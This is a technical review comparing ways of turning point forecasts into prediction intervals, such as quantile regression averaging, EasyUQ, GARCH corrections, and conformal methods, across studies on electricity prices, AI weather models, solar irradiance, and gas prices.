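Suppose a neural network with t-distributed errors gets a better score than boosted trees with normal errors. The difference could come from the forecasters or from the error distributions. To separate the two, researchers run one forecaster, store its held-out forecasts, and give the same forecasts and outcomes to every method of building intervals. Differences in coverage or score then come from how each method treats the errors.

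When only the error distribution changes, scores usually differ little, even if coverage differs a lot. If the errors are normal and the fitted scale is 10% too small, a nominal 90% interval covers only 86% of outcomes, but the expected CRPS is 0.3% worse than with the correct scale. Making the errors themselves 10% smaller would improve the CRPS by 10%. Coverage and scores for the outer quantiles are more informative here because the CRPS mainly reflects the size of the errors, which is the same for every distribution compared.

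The comparison isolates the effect of the error distribution only if every method uses the same information. A method that also uses other variables, or the individual forecasts behind an average, can change the centre of the interval as well as its width. Several of the studies below include some methods that use such extra information.

### Electricity prices in Germany and Spain

Uniejewski compared nine methods on hourly day-ahead electricity prices in Germany and Spain. The test covered 2,377 days from June 2017 to December 2023, which included the pandemic and the price crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. All nine methods were trained on the previous 182 days of forecasts from the same five linear autoregressions, which differed only in how they transformed the prices.

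Three of the methods add error quantiles to the average of the five forecasts. They are the Johnson's SU fit, historical simulation with ranked errors, and a simple form of conformal prediction with symmetric intervals.

The other six are versions of quantile regression averaging, which Nowotarski and Weron introduced in 2015. It predicts each percentile as a weighted sum of the point forecasts plus a constant:

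q(τ) = b₀ + b₁ŷ₁ + … + b₅ŷ₅.

The weights minimise the pinball loss over the 182 days, with a separate regression for each percentile and hour. A simpler version uses only the averaged forecast, q(τ) = b₀ + b₁ŷ. If b₁ were 1 for every percentile, this would be historical simulation. If b₁ is 0.9 for the 5th percentile and 1.1 for the 95th, the 90% interval widens by 0.2 euros for each extra euro in the forecast. A third version runs a separate regression on each of the five forecasts and averages the resulting probabilities. Uniejewski also tested a smoothed form of each.

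The table gives the coverage of nominal 90% intervals and two average pinball losses, one over all 99 percentiles and one over the five lowest and five highest.

| Method | Coverage, Germany | Coverage, Spain | Loss, all percentiles, Germany | Loss, all percentiles, Spain | Loss, extreme percentiles, Germany | Loss, extreme percentiles, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson's SU errors | 87.2% | 87.1% | 5.860 | 3.717 | 1.813 | 1.187 |
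| Ranked errors | 87.0% | 86.9% | 5.856 | 3.716 | 1.794 | 1.178 |
| Conformal prediction | 87.8% | 87.6% | 5.873 | 3.723 | 1.779 | 1.168 |
| Quantile regression, five forecasts | 84.1% | 84.0% | 5.869 | 3.727 | 1.845 | 1.214 |
| Quantile regression, averaged forecast | 85.5% | 85.9% | 5.805 | 3.700 | 1.744 | 1.166 |
| Smoothed, averaged forecast | 87.6% | 88.0% | 5.791 | 3.691 | 1.718 | 1.147 |
| Smoothed, averaged probabilities | 88.1% | 88.6% | 5.782 | 3.679 | 1.705 | 1.124 |

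All the intervals covered less than the nominal 90%. With 2,377 days of data for each hour of the day, an interval passes the Kupiec test at the 5% level if its coverage is between about 89% and 91%. Only the last method in the table passed for at least half the hours, and only in Spain and at the more lenient 1% level.

A better error distribution would not have fixed this shortfall, because ranked errors, which assume no shape, gave almost the same coverage as the Johnson's SU fit. The short record accounts for at most a third of the shortfall. With the usual ways of computing quantiles, ranked-error intervals from 182 independent errors have an expected coverage of 89.0% to 89.5%. The rest probably comes from changes in the size of the errors, which a six-month window follows only with a delay. The measured coverages are averages over six and a half years, so coverage during the price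 crisis may have been much lower.

In the extreme percentiles, the Johnson's SU distribution had losses about 1% higher than those of ranked errors in both markets, so the fitted shape brought no benefit even at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Its main advantage over 182 ranked errors would be at more extreme levels, such as 99.9%, which the study did not test. Uniejewski did not test normal errors either, so the results do not show how much Johnson's SU improves on the simplest choice.

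Conformal prediction had the best coverage of the three error-based methods but the highest pinball loss over all percentiles, a result that Uniejewski calls surprising. The symmetry of its intervals is a likely explanation. If large errors are more common on one side, a symmetric interval can contain the right share of outcomes while both of its limits are at the wrong percentile, which increases the pinball loss without affecting coverage.

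Quantile regression on the averaged forecast shows the opposite pattern. In Germany, its intervals covered 1.7 percentage points less than the Johnson's SU intervals, but its loss in the extreme percentiles was 4% lower. Its intervals can widen or narrow with the forecast price, while the error-based intervals for a given hour have the same width every day. If errors grow with the price, intervals that widen on expensive days miss by smaller amounts, which can lower the loss even if they miss more often.

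Giving the regression all five forecasts separately made it worse. The five forecasts are very similar, and six coefficients estimated from 182 days partly fit noise. The intervals are then too narrow for the same reason that intervals based on in-sample errors are.

### What smoothing adds

Smoothing raised coverage in every version of quantile regression. It treats each past error as a small normal distribution around the recorded value instead of a single point. The standard deviation of this added noise is

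H = 1.06 σ / n^(1/5),

where σ measures the spread of the regression's in-sample errors and n is the number of days. With n = 182, H is about 0.37σ. If the errors are normal, the added noise raises their total standard deviation by a factor of √(1 + 0.37²) = 1.07, so the intervals become about 7% wider.

The results match this calculation. With the averaged forecast, smoothing raised German coverage from 85.5% to 87.6%. If errors were normal, making the intervals about 6% wider would have the same effect. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra width, which any method could add. The Johnson's SU intervals would have had to be about 8% wider to reach 90%, again assuming normal errors. A fairer test would compare smoothing with Johnson's SU intervals widened by a factor learned from earlier coverage.

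The best smoothed method improved on Johnson's SU by only 1.3% in Germany and 1.0% in Spain over all percentiles, but by about 6% in the extreme ones. Uniejewski reports that this method's advantage over every other method was statistically significant, even over the unsmoothed version with averaged probabilities, whose German loss of 5.785 was only 0.05% higher. With this much data, even a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant.

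### The value of the intervals to a trader

Uniejewski also measured the profit from trading with a battery. The trader buys electricity in the hour with the lowest forecast price, paying no more than the upper limit of the interval, and sells in the hour with the highest, accepting no less than the lower limit. In Spain, 94% intervals from the best smoothed method raised profit per megawatt-hour by up to 3.5% compared with orders with no price limit, which need only a point forecast. The figures exclude transaction and investment costs.

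Serafin and Uniejewski used the same trading strategy to compare ways of choosing among the nine methods in Germany. Each day they traded with the method that had performed best over the previous 30 days according to one of six measures. At almost every interval level, the most profitable measure was how often the day's prices had stayed within the two limits used for trading. Choosing by this measure earned more than choosing by the pinball loss over all hours and percentiles. A trader who uses two limits in two particular hours gains little from accuracy at other percentiles and hours, so a method that is slightly worse on average can be the better choice.

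### Neural-network forecasts of the same kind of prices

Uniejewski's forecasting models were linear, so the results are only indirect evidence about machine learning. In *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) used neural networks instead and tested the intervals on German prices from 2020 to 2024. For each hour of each day, they trained 25 small networks on the previous four years of data, all with the same design and differing only through randomness in training. They fitted the interval methods using the last 364 days of forecasts.

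With 25 similar forecasts, ordinary quantile regression overfits even more easily. Lipiecki and Uniejewski therefore required every forecast's weight to be zero or positive. They call this constraint isotonic, or order-preserving, because it ensures that no predicted percentile falls when a network's forecast rises. Without it, a regression might give one network a weight of 3 and a nearly identical one a weight of −2. Such weights can fit past prices well, but they magnify small disagreements between the two networks. The constraint also sets most weights to exactly zero, so the method used only 14% of the forecasts on average.

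The main alternative, lasso quantile regression, also sets many weights to zero, but does so by penalizing large weights. The analyst has to choose the penalty's strength by trying many values. The table gives the average pinball loss of the two ends of each interval, followed by the CRPS in three of the five years. Lipiecki and Uniejewski omit the usual factor of two from the CRPS.

| Method | 98% interval | 90% interval | CRPS, 2020 | CRPS, 2022 | CRPS, 2023 |
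|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked errors | 1.002 | 2.925 | 1.541 | 11.272 | 5.728 |
| Conformal prediction | 0.995 | 2.945 | 1.547 | 11.314 | 5.697 |
| Quantile regression, 25 forecasts | 1.088 | 2.760 | 1.633 | 11.763 | 5.396 |
| Quantile regression, averaged forecast | 0.855 | 2.603 | 1.550 | 11.013 | 5.266 |
| Lasso quantile regression | 0.788 | 2.416 | 1.521 | 11.003 | 5.103 |
| Isotonic quantile regression | 0.781 | 2.427 | 1.521 | 11.014 | 5.134 |

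The isotonic method's loss was 22% lower than the ranked-error method's for 98% intervals and 17% lower for 90% intervals. Over the whole distribution, the improvement averaged about 5% across the five years. As in the earlier study, the choice of method mattered most in the tails.

Quantile regression on the averaged forecast achieves about two thirds of the improvement in the interval losses, and using the forecasts separately adds the rest. The regressions most often selected the lowest forecasts for the low percentiles and the highest forecasts for the high ones, so the intervals widened when the networks disagreed. An error distribution fitted to the average forecast cannot reflect this disagreement, and someone who receives only a single forecast from an outside supplier cannot measure it.

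Ranked errors and conformal prediction had good coverage at the 96% and 98% levels, but their misses fell disproportionately on one side. For conformal prediction, this could be because the intervals are symmetric around the point forecast. Ranked errors keep their signs, so their misses should balance if the error distribution stays the same, and the imbalance suggests that it changed. The CRPS of ranked errors was seven times as high in 2022 as in 2020, and a one-year window mixes errors from very different market conditions.

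The isotonic method matched the lasso and has no penalty to tune. It took about 20 seconds per day of forecasts, compared with 600 for the lasso and a millisecond for ranked errors. The study included no parametric error distribution, so it does not show how Johnson's SU or t errors would do with these networks. Johnson's SU closely matched ranked errors in the earlier study, so it seems unlikely to do much better than them here unless its scale also varies over time or with the forecast.

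### EasyUQ, a distribution without a formula

Quantile regression lets the interval's width depend on the forecast but assumes that each percentile is a straight-line function of it. Walz, Henzi and colleagues (2023) drop that assumption in *Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)*. Their method needs only past forecasts and outcomes, and it has no parameters to tune. It assumes only that, for any threshold, the probability that the outcome exceeds it does not fall as the forecast rises.

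The underlying technique is isotonic distributional regression. It works as follows:

1. Sort the past cases by their forecasts.
2. Pick a threshold. Mark each case 1 if the outcome was at or below it, and 0 otherwise.
3. Go through the marks from the lowest forecast to the highest. Wherever a value rises, replace it and its neighbour by their average, and continue until the values never rise. These are the estimated probabilities of an outcome at or below the threshold.
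4. Repeat for every outcome in the record. Together, the probabilities give a full distribution for each past forecast.
5. For a new forecast that falls between two past ones, interpolate between their distributions.

For example, suppose five days have temperature forecasts of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 degrees and outcomes of 11, 10, 16, 13 and 19. With a threshold of 13, the marks are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The third and fourth are in the wrong order, so both become 0.5, and the probabilities are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0. After the same steps for the other thresholds, the distribution for a forecast of 14 gives 13 and 16 degrees a probability of 50% each. The distribution for a new forecast of 17, halfway between 16 and 18, gives 25% to 13 degrees, 25% to 16 and 50% to 19.

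The fitted distributions have the lowest CRPS on the past data of any set that satisfies the ordering assumption. Their spread, skewness and tails can change with the forecast. Biases need no separate correction because the distributions consist of past outcomes rather than past errors.

Relying on past outcomes also has a weakness, because basic EasyUQ gives no probability to any value that has not already occurred. When prices reach new highs, the upper limit of its interval cannot exceed the highest recorded price, whereas historical simulation can still add past errors to a high forecast. A smoothed version of EasyUQ spreads each past outcome over nearby values using a normal or Student t curve. The tails of the forecast distribution then depend on the chosen curve, which brings back a parametric assumption.

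The ordering assumption can also fail when the spread varies. Suppose outcomes are normally distributed around the forecast, with a standard deviation of 1 when the forecast is 10 and 2 when it is 11. The 5th percentile then falls from 8.4 to 7.7 as the forecast rises, which the method does not allow. Walz and colleagues argue that such violations are usually minor, because the spread typically changes little and the distributions cross only far out in the tails. Changes in volatility are a more serious problem when the forecast does not reflect them. EasyUQ gives the same distribution for the same forecast in calm and turbulent periods, so it cannot replace GARCH.

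The method also needs a lot of data. Under the conditions Walz and colleagues consider, the largest error in its estimated probabilities shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of cases. Halving that error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times as much for a correctly specified parametric distribution.

This may explain why the technique did poorly in the German electricity study, which had only 364 cases for each hour. Lipiecki and Uniejewski found that its coverage was poor at every level they tested. Its loss was 18% higher than that of ranked errors for 98% intervals but 4% lower for 90% intervals. It had the best CRPS of all methods in 2023, when prices had fallen after the crisis but the record still contained very high ones. An earlier study by Lipiecki, Uniejewski and Weron also found it weaker than conformal prediction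 and quantile regression averaging when used alone.

### Where a changing shape matters: temperature and rain

Walz and colleagues compared EasyUQ with a form of conformal prediction that corrects the forecast with a linear regression and adds past errors to the result, so its distributions all have essentially the same shape and width. They trained both methods on forecasts for 2010 to 2016 and tested them on upper-air temperature in 2017 and 2018 at 2,048 points around the world, almost 3 million cases.

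Three days ahead, EasyUQ had a CRPS of 0.736 degrees and conformal prediction had 0.731 when both started from the European weather centre's high-resolution physics-based forecast. When both started from a neural network's forecast, the scores were 1.671 and 1.673. The choice of interval method therefore changed the score by less than 1%, while using the physics-based forecast instead of the neural network's cut it by more than half. Walz and colleagues say the two methods scored similarly because a normal distribution with constant variance usually suits temperature forecasts well, so a more flexible method can improve little.

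Rainfall is often exactly zero, never negative, and harder to predict when the forecast is high. For daily rainfall at Frankfurt airport, one day ahead, EasyUQ had a CRPS of 0.732 millimetres, compared with 0.886 for conformal prediction. Treating negative values in the conformal predictions as zero rainfall improved their CRPS to 0.850, but EasyUQ's was still 14% lower. Five days ahead, EasyUQ's CRPS was 9% lower than that of the corrected conformal predictions.

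The test did not include a parametric distribution designed for rainfall, such as one with a separate probability of zero. Such distributions exist, but the analyst has to choose a suitable family for each weather variable. EasyUQ handles the zeros and the changing spread without that choice.

### Intervals for an AI weather model

Pangu-Weather is a neural network that forecasts global weather from the current state of the atmosphere, without using physical equations. It gives one value for each variable, place and time. In *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models*, Bülte, Horat and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of turning these values into distributions. They trained the methods that needed it on forecasts from 2018 to 2021, and tested all of them over Europe in 2022, up to almost eight days ahead.

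Two of the methods work on the finished forecast. EasyUQ is fitted separately at each location, and a distributional network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. A third approach runs Pangu-Weather 50 times from slightly different starting conditions and treats the results as a distribution. The most successful version of this approach changed the starting conditions by adding scaled differences between randomly chosen past weather states.

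The benchmark was the European weather centre's ensemble, which also has 50 runs but uses a physics-based model. The table gives the CRPS for temperature two metres above the ground, in degrees, and for the east–west wind at ten metres, in metres per second.

| Variable and hours ahead | Physics-based ensemble | Pangu-Weather, 50 runs | Pangu-Weather with EasyUQ | Pangu-Weather with normal distribution from a network |
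|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 6–48 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Temperature, 48–120 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Temperature, 120 or more | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Wind, 6–48 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Wind, 48–120 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Wind, 120 or more | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.70 | 1.68 |

The network with normal output scored slightly better than EasyUQ throughout, but this is not evidence for the normal distribution. EasyUQ used only the forecast of the variable in question. The network also used the location and Pangu-Weather's forecasts of other variables, and was trained on all 35,200 grid points together. It could use this information to improve the mean as well as the spread. At most, the comparison shows that a normal shape did no obvious harm to the CRPS, which is a weak test of the far tails.

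Bülte and colleagues repeated the comparison with FourCastNet, an older and less accurate AI weather model. For temperature over the first 48 hours, the CRPS was 0.56 with EasyUQ and 0.54 with the network. Changing the weather model therefore changed the CRPS by 0.13, while changing the error method changed it by 0.02. With FourCastNet, the two methods beat the physics-based ensemble only for temperature, and only up to about 50 hours ahead.

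PIT histograms showed the best calibration for EasyUQ and the normal network. The 50-run Pangu-Weather distributions were clearly too narrow for temperature and wind, but beyond 120 hours they had better scores than the two well-calibrated methods. One likely reason is that averaging many runs gives a more accurate centre when the weather is hard to predict. Another is that the runs spread out more on some days than on others. A distribution based on a single forecast can reproduce this variation only to the extent that the forecast value indicates uncertainty.

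The comparison with the physics-based ensemble favours Pangu-Weather in two ways. First, EasyUQ and the network correct systematic errors at each location, but Bülte and colleagues did not correct the ensemble because they could not obtain enough of its past forecasts. They cite a Norwegian study by Bremnes and colleagues, in which Pangu-Weather and physics-based forecasts were of very similar quality after both had been corrected. Second, the forecasts were checked against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also supplied Pangu-Weather's training data and starting conditions, while the ensemble started from a different analysis of the atmosphere.

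One year of test data also leaves sampling error, because weather on successive days is related. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) reanalysed the temperature forecasts to account for this, comparing the models at 31 horizons. On average, about three of 31 separate 90% confidence intervals would miss the true difference, so they calculated wider bands that should contain all the true differences at once with 90% probability. To preserve the dependence between days, they resampled the scores in blocks of 12 days.

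Pangu-Weather with EasyUQ was significantly better than the ensemble up to about 100 hours ahead, the ensemble was better beyond about 150 hours, and neither was significantly better in between. The largest improvements over the ensemble were in coastal and mountainous areas, but Pohle and colleagues treat their maps as exploratory because the number of locations far exceeds the number of test days. They did not include the network with normal output, so they give no confidence band for its small advantage over EasyUQ.

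Some AI weather models produce distributions themselves, so they do not need a separate error model. Bülte and colleagues name AtmoRep, NeuralGCM and GenCast, all from 2023, as first steps towards this. However, Pohle and colleagues still describe the restriction to point forecasts as a major limitation of many current AI weather models. Methods such as EasyUQ remain useful for those models and require far less computation than running a model 50 times.

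### Several forecasters and several error models for sunlight

Comparing error methods on one fixed forecaster shows which method suits that forecaster. Testing each method with several forecasters also shows whether the methods rank the same for all of them. Such studies are uncommon. *Comparison of statistical post-processing methods for probabilistic NWP forecasts of solar radiation* (2019) notes that relatively few solar papers set out to compare multiple regression methods on the same data.

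GARCH is a natural candidate for solar forecasts because passing clouds make errors cluster. In *Probabilistic forecasting of the solar irradiance with recursive ARMA and GARCH models*, David, Ramahatana and colleagues (2016) combined an ARMA forecast with GARCH errors and updated both as new measurements arrived. They report point forecasts as accurate as those of machine-learning methods. Calibration was similar to that in other solar studies, despite a strong assumption about the error distribution. This comparison across studies is weak evidence, though, because sunlight is much easier to predict in some places than in others.

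David, Mazorra Aguiar and Lauret (2018) ran a more direct test in *Comparison of intraday probabilistic forecasting of solar irradiance using only endogenous data*. They forecast irradiance one to six hours ahead from past irradiance alone, using 20 of the 21 possible combinations of three point forecasters and seven error methods. The point forecasters were an ARMA model, a neural network and a model that combines autoregression with a dynamical system. The error methods were GARCH, resampled errors, and five kinds of quantile regression, including versions based on neural networks, random forests and boosted trees.

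No combination clearly beat the others, but linear quantile regression, a weighted version of it, and boosted trees gave accurate intervals with all three point forecasters. GARCH did not, so modelling the changing variance gave it no clear advantage here.

The clear-sky index, the measured irradiance divided by the irradiance expected under a cloudless sky, may explain why. The division removes the daily and seasonal cycles, and David and colleagues found that the index also helps to predict the distribution of the errors. Under a clear sky the next few hours are often predictable, whereas broken cloud can cause large errors in either direction. Quantile regression can relate the width of the interval directly to the index, but a GARCH equation reflects these conditions only through recent errors unless the analyst adds the index to it.

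## Rolling tests when volatility changes

Average scores over a whole test period do not show whether intervals widen at the right time. In a rolling test, the analyst moves the forecast date forward one step at a time, refits the error model to recent errors, and measures coverage over short periods. Cho and Matteson tested GARCH error models this way on forecasts from three time-series foundation models, large neural networks trained on many series so they can forecast a new one without further training. These models also estimate their own uncertainty, but not always reliably. On daily bike rentals in Washington, their 80% intervals had roughly the right average coverage, but coverage fell below 60% over some runs of 100 forecasts. The errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks.

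### Correcting a model's stated spread

Each foundation model outputs a point forecast ŷ and nine quantiles of the outcome, from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Cho and Matteson first reduce the quantiles to a single stated spread σ̂. They choose the σ that brings the normal quantiles ŷ + σz(p) as close as possible to the model's quantiles Q(p) by least squares, which gives

σ̂ = Σ z(p)(Q(p) − ŷ) / Σ z(p)².

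If the model's quantiles are exactly normal, σ̂ is their standard deviation. The remaining steps are as follows:

1. Take the last 256 errors at the same forecast horizon and divide each by the spread stated for that date.
2. Fit six candidate models to the first 80% of these scaled errors: GARCH, GJR-GARCH and EGARCH, each with normal or skewed t errors.
3. Keep the candidate whose coverage on the other 20% is closest to nominal, and refit it to all 256.
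4. Forecast the standard deviation s of the next scaled error, and report the interval from ŷ + σ̂s q(α/2) to ŷ + σ̂s q(1 − α/2), where q(p) is a quantile of the fitted error distribution.

Suppose a model forecasts 100 with a predicted standard deviation of 5. If errors are normal, the uncorrected 80% interval is 100 ± 6.4. If recent errors have been larger than predicted and the scaling factor s is 1.3, the interval widens to 100 ± 8.3. If the predicted standard deviation is already right, s stays near 1 and the interval hardly changes.

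The choice among the six candidates is noisy because it depends on only 51 forecasts. Over that many forecasts, the coverage of a perfectly calibrated 80% interval has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points.

### Methods that react only to misses

Cho and Matteson compared their intervals with four conformal methods, two of which make a small adjustment after every outcome. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the nominal miss rate by the rule given earlier, αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ), and takes the matching quantile of recent errors. Quantile tracking adjusts the half-width q itself:

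qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + γ(missₜ − α).

With a target miss rate of 20%, a miss adds 0.8γ to the half-width and a hit subtracts 0.2γ. One miss therefore cancels four hits, and the width stops drifting when one outcome in five falls outside the interval.

In the main experiments, γ was 0.005 for adaptive conformal inference and 5% of the recent mean absolute error for quantile tracking. For normal errors, a single miss then widens an 80% interval by about 1% under adaptive conformal inference and 2.5% under quantile tracking. Neither adjustment depends on how far outside the interval the outcome fell, whereas GARCH widens the next interval more after a larger error. With the parameters used earlier, an error of three standard deviations widens it by 34%.

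### The volatility-jump theorem

Cho and Matteson prove that this difference matters after a large jump in volatility. In their setting, the scaled errors have a standard deviation of about v until it jumps to v + Δ. Each method receives one error from the new regime before setting the next half-width. The correct half-width is c(v + Δ), where c is the 1 − α quantile of the absolute standardised error.

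Quantile tracking can have widened by at most γ, which does not depend on Δ. Its half-width is therefore wrong by at least cΔ minus a bounded amount. The GARCH variance includes the latest squared error, which grows with Δ². Its half-width is wrong by at most

c[1 − a(1 − ρ)]Δ

plus a bounded amount. Here a is a lower bound on the fitted shock weight, and the result assumes that the first squared error after the jump lies within a fraction ρ of the new variance. Given such an error, the probability that GARCH is closer to the correct width by any fixed margin approaches 1 as Δ grows. A corollary extends the result to any other method whose half-width falls short by as much as quantile tracking's.

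The theorem covers only the first forecast after a very large upward jump is observed. It does not cover later forecasts, falls in volatility, or isolated large errors after which GARCH widens the interval needlessly. It also assumes that the fitted GARCH parameters stay within fixed bounds, even though the data used to estimate them include the extreme error.

A GARCH interval can be closer to the correct width than a quantile-tracking interval and still have poor coverage. Suppose volatility makes a very large jump, the shock weight is 0.1, and the first error after the jump equals one new standard deviation. The next GARCH interval has only about √0.1, or 32%, of the correct width. With normal errors, a nominal 80% interval then covers about 31% of outcomes, while quantile tracking would cover almost none.

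### Local coverage on four daily series

The experiments used daily bike rentals in Washington, electricity demand in New York State, nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena, and the flow of the Colorado River in Utah. The foundation models were small versions of Chronos and Moirai, and TimesFM with 200 million parameters. On each of about 3,000 dates per series, each model received the previous 256 days and forecast 1 to 16 days ahead. The main tests used 80% intervals because the models' lowest and highest quantiles are 10% and 90%.

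Cho and Matteson computed the coverage of every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and took its root-mean-square difference from 80%. This local coverage error is above zero even for perfect intervals. If hits (outcomes inside the interval) are independent, the number of hits in 100 forecasts has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so chance alone gives an error of about 0.04.

The 0.04 benchmark for departures from nominal coverage should be larger when hits are dependent. *Conformal Coverage of Time Series* (2026) illustrates this with hourly electricity demand in New England. Over a year of 8,760 hours, the coverage of a 90% interval has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points if hits are independent. If all 24 hours of a day hit or missed together, the standard error would be 1.6 points. Forecasts several days ahead overlap, so their misses also tend to cluster, and 0.04 is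 too strict for them.

The table gives the results for TimesFM, averaged over forecasts one to four days ahead. The last column compares the median widths of the GARCH-corrected intervals and the model's own intervals.

| Series | Coverage, own intervals | Coverage, GARCH-corrected | Local error, own intervals | Local error, quantile tracking | Local error, adaptive conformal | Local error, GARCH-corrected | Change in width |
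|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 72.1% | 79.1% | 0.103 | 0.126 | 0.161 | 0.048 | +19% |
| Bike rentals | 78.2% | 81.6% | 0.073 | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.045 | +10% |
| Colorado River | 81.0% | 81.1% | 0.094 | 0.187 | 0.192 | 0.062 | −13% |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 75.9% | 78.3% | 0.089 | 0.099 | 0.160 | 0.063 | +8% |

For electricity demand, the correction reduced local coverage error to near the level expected from chance. Part of this gain came from wider intervals overall, because the average coverage of the model's own intervals was 7.9 percentage points too low. The correction also improved the timing of when intervals widened and narrowed. After subtracting the average shortfall and chance variation, local coverage varied by about 5 points with the model's own intervals and 2.5 points with the corrected ones.

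The Colorado River results are clearer evidence on timing, because average coverage was already right and did not change, while local coverage error fell by a third and the median interval narrowed.

The GARCH correction had the lowest local coverage error in 34 of the 36 combinations of four series, three models and three horizon ranges. The exceptions were the Chronos and Moirai forecasts of nitrogen dioxide 9 to 16 days ahead, where the models' own intervals had slightly lower error.

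The correction's main drawback is that it can make intervals too wide. On bike rentals, the corrected intervals were wider than the models' own in seven of nine combinations, and 9 to 16 days ahead they covered about 85% of outcomes instead of 80%. For TimesFM at those horizons, they were 18% wider, but local coverage error fell only from 0.080 to 0.077.

Cho and Matteson report no interval scores, so it is unclear whether the better local coverage was worth the extra width. The widths they report are medians, which can hide very wide intervals after large shocks.

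### How the conformal methods ranked

Besides adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking, the experiments included two conformal methods that train additional models. EnbPI trains an ensemble of regressions on resampled data and ranks their errors. SPCI uses a random forest to predict quantiles of the next error from the previous 20. Averaging over all 36 combinations gives this ranking:

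| Method | Average local coverage error |
|---|---|
| GARCH correction | 0.074 |
| Model's own intervals | 0.103 |
| Quantile tracking | 0.133 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 0.162 |
| SPCI | 0.168 |
| EnbPI | 0.185 |

In Cho and Matteson's results, quantile tracking had the lowest error of the four conformal methods in 32 of the 36 combinations, and SPCI had the lowest in the other four. The models' own intervals had lower error than all four methods in 35 combinations. Cho and Matteson contradict these results when they write that SPCI was the best conformal method and that adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking had the largest errors.

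The conformal methods probably did worse than GARCH partly because they did not use the stated spread. Quantile tracking, for example, adjusted a half-width in the units of the outcome, although the stated spread already showed which days would be harder to predict. Applying it to the scaled errors would have been a fairer comparison. GARCH's improvement over the models' own intervals, from 0.103 to 0.074, is therefore better evidence for it than its larger lead over the conformal methods.

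The step size also put quantile tracking at a disadvantage. With the step size doubled, quantile tracking had a lower local coverage error than GARCH in eight of the nine nitrogen dioxide combinations, though its intervals were 7% to 15% wider. GARCH still did clearly better on electricity demand. For both quantile tracking and adaptive conformal inference, every increase in step size reduced local coverage error, up to the largest value tested, so the best step size may be larger still.

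A low local coverage error does not prove that intervals are useful, because a regular mix of infinitely wide and empty intervals would also have a low error. Large step sizes can cause a milder version of this problem. In *The Cost of Coverage*, Somers (2026) applied adaptive conformal inference to day-ahead boosted-tree forecasts for a British wind farm. Raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 left coverage at 90%, but increased the average width from 45% to 71% of the farm's capacity and worsened the interval score from 0.58 to 0.83.

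### Longer horizons and higher coverage levels

The GARCH correction helps less at longer horizons. It reduced the models' average local coverage error by 35% at 1 to 4 days ahead, compared with 24% at 9 to 16 days. Cho and Matteson attribute the weaker results at long horizons to GARCH variance forecasts returning to their long-run level.

Feedback also arrives later. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) study forecasts τ steps ahead, for which the update becomes

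αₜ₊τ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

At a horizon of 16 days, this amounts to 16 separate sequences, each of which changes only every sixteenth day. El Halabi and Brandt compare the delay with the errors' memory, which is the time their predictable pattern takes to fade. In simulations with GARCH errors, the ratio of the two helped identify when dividing errors by a volatility estimate improved the intervals and when it worsened them. In the earlier GARCH example, a volatility shock loses half its effect in 13.5 steps, so more than half is gone after 16.

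At the 90% level, the GARCH correction had a lower local coverage error than every conformal method in all 36 combinations. At the 95% level, it did so in all 12 combinations one to four days ahead, but in only 16 of the 24 at longer horizons. These comparisons exclude the models' own intervals, which were the GARCH correction's strongest competitor at 80%, because the models do not output the quantiles needed for 90% and 95% intervals.

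The 95% intervals also covered too little. For the Colorado River 9 to 16 days ahead, they covered 88% to 89% of outcomes, so they missed more than twice the intended 5%. Quantile tracking covered 94% to 95%, but its median widths were about four to six times as large. Cho and Matteson suggest that errors in the assumed distribution matter more in the tails and add to the problem of fading volatility forecasts.

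### Gas prices during and after a shock

European gas prices are a harsher test because their volatility rose far beyond anything in the training data. *Interval Forecasts for Gas Prices in the Face of Structural Breaks* (Schlueter, Pappert and Neumann, 2024) uses 3,123 daily prices of next-month gas at the Dutch TTF hub, from September 2010 to January 2023. The standard deviation of daily price changes was 0.45 euros before July 2021 and 11.54 euros afterwards.

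The comparison covered two statistical models and three kinds of neural network. The first statistical model was fully parametric and combined ARMA with skewed t errors and a GARCH variant in which the standard deviation depends on the absolute size of the last error. The second was semiparametric. It used a t copula, which describes how successive values depend on one another and allows extreme values to cluster, and it estimated the distribution of the values themselves by smoothing past data instead of assuming a formula.

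The three networks output the two limits of the interval directly: a multilayer perceptron (a basic network without memory), a temporal convolutional network (which slides small filters along the series) and an LSTM. Training used either the pinball loss or a "quality-driven" loss that penalises width and undercoverage.

Schlueter and colleagues say all the models performed reasonably well in the calm period before the shock, but they give no figures for it. Their tables date the shock from June 2021 to January 2022, while parts of the text place it between summer 2022 and spring 2023. The shock test period has 165 trading days, which fits the earlier dates. If those dates are right, neither test period includes the mid-2022 price peak. The second test period covers 60 trading days from October 2022 to January 2023. All intervals are nominally 90%, and widths and scores are in euros.

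| Model | Coverage, shock | Width, shock | Interval score, shock | Coverage, after | Width, after | Interval score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA with GARCH variant | 83.6% | 14.8 | 27.0 | 88.3% | 27.1 | 42.3 |
| t copula | 58.2% | 10.7 | 36.7 | 83.3% | 25.1 | 38.6 |
| Perceptron, pinball loss | 83.6% | 19.1 | 33.4 | 88.5% | 31.4 | 43.8 |
| Perceptron, quality-driven loss | 90.7% | 22.1 | 30.3 | 97.8% | 61.6 | 64.5 |
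| Convolutional, pinball loss | 63.0% | 11.6 | 40.2 | 89.5% | 35.0 | 51.3 |
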